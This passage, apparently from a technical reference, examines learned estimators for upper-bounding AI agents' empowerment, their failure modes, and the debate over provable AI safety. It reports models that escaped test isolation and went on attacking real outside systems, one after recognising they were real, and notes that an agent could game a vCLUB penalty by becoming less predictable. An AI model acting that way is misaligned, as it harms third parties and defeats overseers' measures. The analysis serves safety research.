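Developers know p(s′|a) for simulators and for networks whose noise they added themselves. Elsewhere they usually don't, so *CLUB* also proposes a learned variant, vCLUB. A network m(s′|a) learns to predict the result from the action, and its predictions replace the true probabilities:

$$I_{vCLUB} = \mathbb{E}_{p(a,s')}\big[\log m(s'|a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(a)p(s')}\big[\log m(s'|a)\big]$$

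If the model ignores the action, vCLUB is zero, because real and shuffled pairs contain the same results in the same proportions and the two averages are therefore equal. The true value for the two-button machine is 0.531 bits, so vCLUB is not an upper bound in this case. The learned version of the leave-one-out bound fails in the same way, because its numerator and denominator are then equal.

A model doesn't have to ignore the action entirely to cause trouble. With equal presses, a model that gives the matching lamp a probability of c yields 0.4 log₂(c/(1 − c)) bits:

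| Probability the model gives the matching lamp | vCLUB (bits) | Upper bound on 0.531? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ignores the button) | 0 | no |
| 0.6 | 0.234 | no |
| 0.7 | 0.489 | no |
| 0.9 (correct) | 1.268 | yes |
| 0.99 | 2.652 | yes |

The figure is too low for any c below about 0.715, so underconfident models are the dangerous ones here. A decoder still gives a valid lower bound whether it is overconfident or underconfident.

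*CLUB* says openly that vCLUB "no longer guarantees" an upper bound, and gives a condition under which it remains one. Write m(a, s′) for the pairs that would occur if actions came from the real source and results from the model. Then

$$I_{vCLUB} - I = D_{KL}\big(p(a)p(s')\,\|\,m(a,s')\big) - D_{KL}\big(p(a,s')\,\|\,m(a,s')\big)$$

vCLUB is an upper bound if the divergence of the real pairs from the model is no greater than that of the shuffled pairs. The theorem states this as a sufficient condition, and its proof shows that it is also necessary. For the model that assigns 0.7 to the matching lamp, the divergence is 0.168 bits for real pairs and 0.126 for shuffled pairs, so vCLUB falls short by 0.042 bits.

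A tester can't confirm the condition from samples alone. The difference between the two divergences equals vCLUB minus the mutual information, so confirming that it isn't negative would mean confirming that the mutual information is no greater than vCLUB, which is what the tester wanted to find out. But samples can sometimes refute the condition. If a decoder establishes a lower bound of 0.5 bits and vCLUB is 0.489 bits, vCLUB is not an upper bound.

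*CLUB* also proves a weaker guarantee. If the model's divergence from the truth is at most ε, vCLUB is either an upper bound on the mutual information or within ε of it, so vCLUB + ε is always an upper bound. But the tester needs to know ε, and can't get it from the model's prediction loss alone, because that loss is the sum of the divergence and the environment's real noise.

For example, on the screen that shows 100 apparently random bits, a model that assigns equal probability to every display has a loss of 100 bits and a vCLUB of zero, whether the display is noise or a scrambled copy of what the agent typed. Both ε and the mutual information are zero if the display is noise and 100 bits if it is a scrambled copy. The paper argues in an appendix that a large network with enough data makes ε small, but the analysis assumes Gaussian noise of known variance and a bound on the network's error.

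### Why good training doesn't guarantee the bound

Training can produce a model that ignores the action even when nobody intends it. In the locked corridor, for example, a model trained on 500 failed attempts does best by always predicting the corridor.

Even unlimited data doesn't solve the problem if the model has the wrong form. The experiments in *CLUB* use a model that predicts a Gaussian distribution of results for each action. Suppose a lever controls a cart on a track. In one position, the cart moves 1 metre left or right with equal probability. In the other, it stays put half the time and otherwise moves √2 metres left or right with equal probability. The distance moved always shows which position the lever was in, so if an agent uses both positions equally often, the mutual information between lever position and cart movement is 1 bit. But the average displacement is zero and the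 variance is 1 in both cases, so the best-fitting Gaussian is the same for both lever positions and vCLUB is zero.

The published tests are more favourable, although they cover data for which the answer is known. *CLUB* tested vCLUB on 20-dimensional Gaussian data with true mutual information from 2 to 10 nats, and on a version in which a cubic function distorts one variable. In both, vCLUB's estimates were mostly above the true value and had the lowest bias of the methods compared. For the undistorted data, the true conditional distribution and the model's are both Gaussian.

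Liang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Factorized Contrastive Learning*, repeated the Gaussian test with 20, 50, 100 and 200 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, vCLUB fell to zero instead of following the true value. A larger network or more careful training might have prevented this. But a tester without the true values would have seen only an "upper bound" near zero, which in an empowerment test would suggest that the AI has almost no power.

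### NCE-CLUB: a critic in place of the model

Liang and colleagues propose an alternative, NCE-CLUB. They wanted to train networks on paired data, such as images and captions, and to discard what the two had in common when it was irrelevant to the task. Their method already used InfoNCE, so they put its critic into the CLUB formula:

$$I_{NCE\text{-}CLUB} = \mathbb{E}_{p(a,s')}\big[f^*(a,s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(a)p(s')}\big[f^*(a,s')\big]$$

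Here f* is the best possible InfoNCE critic. Its scores equal the logarithm of the true conditional probability plus an unknown term that depends on only one member of the pair. This term has the same average over real and shuffled pairs, so it cancels, and NCE-CLUB equals CLUB with the true probabilities. Liang and colleagues say the upper bound comes "for free", because the same critic gives both the lower and upper bounds.

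The proof requires the best possible critic, which no finite amount of training guarantees. Liang and colleagues update the critic on just one batch per update of the rest of the network, and report that this works well. A critic that gives every pair the same score yields zero bits, as a model that ignores the action does in vCLUB. A critic equivalent to the 0.7 model yields the same 0.489 bits for the two-button machine.

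In the Gaussian tests, NCE-CLUB was more stable than vCLUB and closer to the true value, so it is the better estimator for such data. These results don't make it an upper bound for an agent whose most important actions were missing from the critic's training data.

### Häger and Agrell's estimate of capacity

Häger and Agrell try to estimate capacity itself, for channels with unknown probabilities that a tester can use. They start from the dual upper bound and train one network to estimate its divergences and another to produce the reference distribution.

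The first network, T, learns to tell the results of a given input from samples of the reference distribution. Its scores go into the Donsker–Varadhan formula:

$$\hat{D}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{p(s'|a)}\big[T(s',a)\big] - \log \mathbb{E}_{q(s')}\big[e^{T(s',a)}\big]$$

The network takes the input as one of its arguments, so a single network can handle all inputs. In one example, it was also accurate for inputs between those it had trained on.

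The second network turns random numbers into samples from the reference distribution. Training adjusts it to reduce the largest estimated divergence over a fixed grid of inputs. The algorithm then returns to the first network, whose estimates are out of date because the reference has moved, and continues to alternate. The final estimate of the upper bound is the largest estimated divergence on the grid. (If the channel has a limit on average power, the calculation also includes a charge for the power each input uses.)

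Häger and Agrell tested this on four kinds of channel. For one-dimensional signals, they used 15 evenly spaced inputs, 20,000 samples per input and 500 rounds of training, which comes to at least 150 million channel uses.

| Channel | Inputs on the grid | What they compared the estimate with |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, limited average power | 15 | exact formula |
| Gaussian noise, limited amplitude | 15 | published upper and lower bounds |
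| Optical signal of limited intensity | 15 | published bounds and Blahut–Arimoto |
| Optical fibre with nonlinear phase noise | 81 | published lower bound |

The reported estimates came close to the capacity or to the best known lower bound in every case. The fibre channel needed 2,500 rounds because its signals have two components and training took longer to settle. Being close to a lower bound is reasonable evidence that an estimate is accurate, but it doesn't show that the true capacity is below the estimate.

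The reference network comes in two versions. One generates inputs and sends them through the channel, so training it requires a differentiable model of the channel. The other generates outputs directly and can work with a channel that a tester can only observe. Häger and Agrell checked both, but the results they report come from the first.

They also warn that their method "does not guarantee to result in a true upper bound on capacity". The guarantee fails in two places.

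The first source of error is the divergence estimate. With exact averages, the Donsker–Varadhan formula approaches the divergence from below, so an imperfect network underestimates every divergence, and the largest estimate may then be below capacity. For the two-button machine with an even reference, a network that gives every result the same score produces an "upper bound" of 0 bits. Scores equivalent to the 0.7 decoder produce 0.363 bits, the same value that decoder gave as a lower bound. Finite samples add error that can go in either direction, so Häger and Agrell say the estimates are then neither true upper nor true lower bounds.

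Training may widen this leak. The reference network learns to reduce the estimated divergence, which it can do by finding a better reference or by finding one for which the first network's estimates are too low. A penalty on a lower bound has the same defect. Retraining the first network after every change to the reference should help, but the algorithm gives no proof that the retraining was sufficient.

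The second problem is that the maximum has to cover every input, but the algorithm checks only a grid of 15 or 81. Häger and Agrell suggest adding grid points until the estimate stops changing, which is sensible for a smooth channel. In the locked corridor, though, 15 randomly chosen action sequences have a 98.5% chance of all missing the door, and 150 have about an 86% chance. If all 150 miss, the estimate stays at zero even though the tester has made the grid ten times larger, so it appears to have converged.

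Häger and Agrell also suggest replacing the grid with another network that searches for the worst input. A better search would raise the estimate and probably make it more accurate, but the estimate would still approach the maximum from below unless someone proved that no worse input exists. To fix both problems, a tester needs an exact value or a proven upper bound for each divergence, and a proof that covers every input, as in the example of a verified network with Gaussian noise.

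### How recent papers describe the guarantee

vCLUB remains in use, and papers from 2025 and 2026 differ in what they say about it. *LEGO* (2025), which uses vCLUB to make recommender systems forget attributes of their users, is careful. It says that the learned version no longer guarantees an upper bound and restates the condition on the two divergences.

Other papers make the condition sound easier to meet. *Neural Estimation of Information Leakage for Secure Communication System Design* (2025), which estimates how much a transmission reveals to an eavesdropper, says that vCLUB remains an upper bound "under mild conditions". But if the eavesdropper can exploit a pattern that the model has missed, the estimate may be too low, and nothing in the estimate would warn the designer. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Factor Disentanglement for Recommendation in Various Context Scenarios* (2025) trains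 its model by maximum likelihood "to ensure" that the upper bound holds. The cart with two lever positions is a counterexample, because the best-fitting model gives an estimate of zero.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) is about reward models, the networks that score an AI system's answers during training. An appendix gives an attempted proof that vCLUB is an upper bound for any model. It proves the inequality for the true conditional distribution, then substitutes the learned one. The model that ignores the button is a counterexample to the general claim.

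*Quantifying Dimensional Independence in Speech* (2026) reports an interval, with MINE as the lower bound and a variance-clamped CLUB as the upper bound, to get "bounds from multiple directions". MINE can exceed the true value in finite samples, and CLUB with a learned model can fall below it, so the interval may not contain the true value.

### Finding gaps and reducing leaks

These estimators are still useful to a tester who treats their outputs as estimates. If a tester has established a lower bound of 4 bits for an agent and Häger and Agrell's method reports 10, the true value may well be higher than 4. That is a reason to look for a better source distribution or decoder, and the tester could start with the inputs that have the largest estimated divergence. If the method reports 3 bits instead, the upper estimate must be wrong. But if both figures are close to zero, as they would probably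 be in the locked corridor, their agreement doesn't prove anything.

They are mainly used to train systems to reveal less. The algorithm in *CLUB* alternates between updating the model on fresh data and adjusting the system to reduce vCLUB. In one experiment, a network classified handwritten digits while training limited how much information its internal code kept about each image. The best version of vCLUB gave an error rate of 1.06%, compared with 1.17% to 1.29% for three lower-bound estimators. In another, a network trained on plain digits had to recognise digits on coloured backgrounds. It reached 94.6% accuracy with vCLUB and 88.4% with MINE, the best of the lower bounds. The learned versions of the variational and leave-one-out bounds did worse than every lower bound, at about 76%.

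These results suggest that in practice a good training signal matters more than whether an estimator is supposed to err high or low. In the first experiment, vCLUB, which uses a learned model and has no guaranteed bound, did slightly better than CLUB, which used the true conditional probabilities (1.10% against 1.12%, without the sampling shortcut that gave 1.06%). *CLUB* suggests that the learned model adds noise that helps the network generalise.

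A developer could use vCLUB in the same way to penalise an agent's influence on part of its environment. But the formula for the gap shows that the agent can lower vCLUB either by reducing the mutual information or by making its results harder for the model to predict. For example, with a Gaussian model, an agent could lose the influence that changes the average result and keep the kind shown in the cart example. The developer should therefore test the trained agent with a new decoder of a different kind, because a lower bound above zero would prove that some influence remains.

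## What an upper bound in bits would certify

Suppose a developer has a valid proof that an agent's empowerment is at most 5 bits. The proof rules out perfect control over which of 33 rooms the agent ends up in, because that would take 5.04 bits. (The worked figures here and below are original to this reference.)

The proof also limits less reliable control. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a person's empowerment caps how often the person can attain goals that exclude one another, and the same inequality applies to a machine. If an agent pursues one of N such goals, picked at random, and fails with probability e, then

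$$\log_2 N - h(e) - e\,\log_2(N-1) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}$$

where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. With 1,024 rooms and a 5-bit ceiling, e must be at least about 0.40. An agent that complies with the ceiling might therefore still reach whichever of the 1,024 rooms it wants 60% of the time.

### Harm and the one-bit switch

The blackout switch that Amodei and colleagues described adds at most one bit, no matter how many homes depend on it. A 5-bit ceiling would therefore allow an agent five such switches but not a choice among 1,024 wallpapers for an empty office, which takes 10 bits.

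Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, imagines a "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can roam freely but never leave, doing only harmless things such as counting sheep. He uses it to object to Turner's theorems, which treat having more options as having more power. The objection applies equally to a ceiling in bits, because an agent in a large enough Dreamland has more empowerment than one that can switch off a power grid.

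One reply is to limit only the agent's influence over chosen variables. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* already calculates empowerment this way, with a matrix that the paper calls a sensor and that selects which components of the state count. A regulator could select a single variable, whether the grid is working. The ceiling then has to be far below one bit. If doing nothing never causes a blackout, and the agent's most harmful action causes one with probability p, the agent's influence over the grid is

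$$C = \log_2\!\Big(1 + p\,(1-p)^{(1-p)/p}\Big)$$

| Chance that the worst action causes a blackout | Influence over the grid (bits) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 0.32 |
| 10% | 0.055 |
| 1% | 0.0053 |

A ceiling of 0.0053 bits would therefore guarantee that the agent can't cause a blackout with a probability above 1%, provided that blackouts never happen when the agent does nothing. If blackouts also happen for other reasons, an agent under the same ceiling could still raise their probability from about 46% to 54%.

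Influence can be zero when disaster is certain, because it measures only how much the outcome depends on which action the machine takes. If turning the machine on blacks out the grid whatever the machine does next, its measured influence over the grid is zero. To detect this, the calculation has to include leaving the machine off as one of the options.

For a single harmful event, it is simpler to limit the probability directly. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, ask for an upper bound on the probability that an AI system violates a safety specification. Either kind of limit requires someone to name the harmful events in advance, since a limit on influence over the power grid, for example, doesn't cover the water supply.

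Another reply is to combine the ceiling with a measure of value, such as *attainable utility*, the most of a given reward that an agent could obtain from its current state. If the reward is the number of homes without power, the switch scores a million and the wallpapers score zero. Someone then has to put a value on every outcome, including those nobody has foreseen, and part of empowerment's appeal is that it needs no such values. Averaging over many reward functions, as Turner's POWER does, avoids choosing one, but a reward for blackouts may then count no more than a reward for a particular wallpaper.

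The values also have to be accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in for harm may match people's judgement in ordinary situations but stop matching it once a capable system optimises against it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* points out that attainable utility, as Turner and colleagues used it, is calculated from the agent's perspective and doesn't measure what people can do.

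### What a summary omits

Selecting variables means describing the state more coarsely, which can only lower the figure. This is the *data-processing inequality*. If Z is any summary computed from the future state S′, then

$$I(A;Z) \;\le\; I(A;S')$$

The inequality holds for every source distribution, so it also holds for the maximum.

Suppose the 1,024 rooms behind the locked corridor are split evenly across four floors. A summary that records only the floor has five values, counting the corridor, so the agent's empowerment over the summary is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. That is under a 5-bit ceiling, even though the agent can choose any room in the building. If the summary records only whether the building is still standing, and the agent can't affect that, its empowerment over the summary is zero.

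The difference between the two figures is the information that actions carry about the details once the summary is known:

$$I(A;S') = I(A;Z) + I(A;S'\,|\,Z)$$

A tester who can bound both terms gets a bound for the full state. With 256 rooms on a floor, the choice of room adds at most 8 bits, so the total upper bound is 10.3 bits, close to the true value of 10.0. Without a bound on the second term, the tester has proved nothing about which room the agent can reach.

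The inequality means that an upper bound proved for the full state also holds for every summary of it, including summaries nobody has thought of. But the full state includes details such as the choice of wallpaper and the contents of every saved file, so the bound for an agent that writes text runs to thousands of bits.

Details that a summary omits can also matter later. If a robot picks up a key, a summary that records only the robot's location stays the same, but the robot can open more doors tomorrow. A proof about its location is valid over several steps only if it allows for both cases, with and without the key. Dalrymple and colleagues call a simplified description with this property a *sound abstraction*. Roughly, anything the real system can do next must correspond to something the simplified one allows. They note that more abstraction can make verification easier but may make predictions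 less accurate. Soundness makes the upper bound for the summary correct, but that bound still doesn't cover the omitted details.

Agents that react to what they see need extra care. Suppose a lamp lights when the agent's key press matches a random bit that the agent can see but the summary leaves out. The agent can choose whether the lamp lights, so it has one bit of influence. But if it wants the lamp on half the time, its key presses are statistically unrelated to the lamp. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the ordinary data-processing inequality can't be used for such agents, because their actions depend on past events as well as on their goals. A tester can avoid the problem by treating the agent's whole policy as the input to the channel instead of its key presses.

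### When the world model is wrong

A proof of an upper bound relies on a description of the agent's channel, and the bound holds for the real agent only if that description is right. For example, the proven limit for the sealed computer with the eight-value form is 3 bits. Suppose that in 1% of runs, chosen at random, the computer also has a network connection through which the agent can send 1,000 tokens, or 16,600 bits. The agent's empowerment is then about 169 bits, more than 50 times the proven limit.

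Designers' assumptions about isolation sometimes fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had gained access to the real systems of outside organisations, a total of three across the six runs. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the test environment. Neither company knew this until the review. The earliest incidents dated from April 2026. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the incidents.

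Nobody had offered a formal proof that these tests were isolated, but a proof would probably have started from the same false assumption. The six runs don't show how often the assumption was false, because an open connection adds to an agent's capacity in every run where it exists, whether or not the agent uses it.

Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's environment was isolated, but the isolation had a flaw that nobody had known about. Checking that an environment matches its design could catch an open connection like the one in Anthropic's tests, but wouldn't necessarily catch an unknown flaw in the design.

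Dalrymple and colleagues propose explicitly allowing for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. For a ceiling on empowerment, the error bound ε has to hold whatever the agent does, because a capable agent might steer towards situations that the model gets wrong. An error rate measured in ordinary use could therefore be much too low.

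They also suggest monitoring a system while it runs and switching to a trusted backup if the world model appears inaccurate. Anthropic likewise says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

### What an agent could do and what it does

Even with a correct world model, an upper bound on capacity constrains only what an agent could do, which Wilson and colleagues call *objective empowerment*. They distinguish this from the perceived control they measured in their maze, and from *true empowerment*, which is what the agent can actually do. They note that once an agent acts on its preferences, it no longer uses the full range of action distributions, so its empowerment shrinks.

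To show that an agent seeks power, an investigator needs to compare its capacity in the states it heads for with its capacity in the states it passes up. Effective empowerment can't replace capacity in this comparison. Suppose an agent can choose among four rooms, but always begins by fetching a master key that opens 1,024 rooms. Its effective empowerment on the way to the key is zero because it does the same thing every time, yet its capacity rises from 2 bits to 10. The investigator would also have to rule out that the task requires the key, for instance by giving the agent other tasks and checking whether it still fetches the key.

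High effective empowerment isn't evidence of power-seeking either. EELMA gave an inflated score to an agent that had left its test website, apparently out of confusion.

If a proof shows that an agent's capacity is below the ceiling in every state it can reach, no plan can take it above the ceiling, so a developer who wants to limit the agent's power doesn't need to know whether it seeks power. But the proof must cover all those states. Suppose the agent needs ten steps to fetch a key that opens 1,024 rooms, and the proof covers only those ten steps. Having the key may then count as just one more possible outcome, even though it gives the agent access to all the rooms afterwards.

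Thorstad's main criticism of power-seeking theorems concerns the step from capability to disposition. Power may help with a wide range of goals, but it doesn't follow that agents with those goals will pursue power, let alone far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues support claims about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and that a claim of catastrophe needs a separate argument.

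If Thorstad is right, a high capacity shows that an agent has opportunities, but not that it is dangerous. A strict ceiling could then remove useful abilities to prevent something the agent would never do. But a proven ceiling would hold even if he is wrong, so it is most useful when nobody can establish an agent's dispositions.

The incidents at Anthropic suggest that capability can cause harm without any disposition to seek power. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. They were carrying out tasks Anthropic had set, and they mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Disposition still affected how far they went. The oldest of the three models carried on in all four of its runs after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped at that point, though Anthropic says it should have stopped sooner. Anthropic warns that three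 isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name *guaranteed safe AI* for approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. An upper limit on empowerment could be one such specification, and a program that computes the dual upper bound could be its verifier. People disagree about whether anyone can build a world model good enough for these proofs.

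They argue that testing alone can't give enough assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Tegmark goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, saying that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. Drug approval, though, rests largely on clinical trials, which give statistical estimates rather than proofs.

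Dickson (2024) replies in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The verification ruled out certain faults in the code but did not guarantee that the lander would survive. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

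He considers most of the serious AI threats much harder to model than a landing. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and the human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulation would need detailed measurements of its starting state, which nobody can yet make. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says the biological proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't see it as a substitute for other AI safety work.

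Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. An AI system that is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans would itself need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. Every safety strategy also relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

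The argument from dangerous plans is the weakest of these, because an agent that wants to cause a blackout needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a verifier has to bound the results of every plan the agent could follow. The agent's predictions may also be in a form that no human can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that engineers may not be able to build accurate models by hand for systems that deal directly with people or the world economy, and that models learned from data are often confidently wrong in new situations.

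For human behaviour, they suggest a model that allows a set of possible responses without assigning them probabilities. This can keep a proof valid but loosens the bound. If a person might respond differently to each message an agent could send, only the number of different messages limits the agent's influence through that person.

A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that it attacks a more ambitious proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues make. Checking whether a DNA synthesiser can produce certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. The proposal's near-term examples also include machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI hardware that works only in a permitted place or for a limited time. Proofs of this kind are much more plausible, because designers can build the system to be easy to verify. Proving an upper bound on what an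 agent can send through a narrow interface similarly requires a model of the interface, but not of everything that might happen to the messages afterwards.

Dickson's remaining objection is that, even in these narrow cases, someone has to check that the machine in use is the one the proof describes, with no hidden connections or manufacturing defects. He expects this to require intensive and continuous physical inspection, with access to hardware, source code and designs that leading AI companies are unlikely to grant. Users who reach an AI system over the internet can't make this check, because they can't know which system is answering them.
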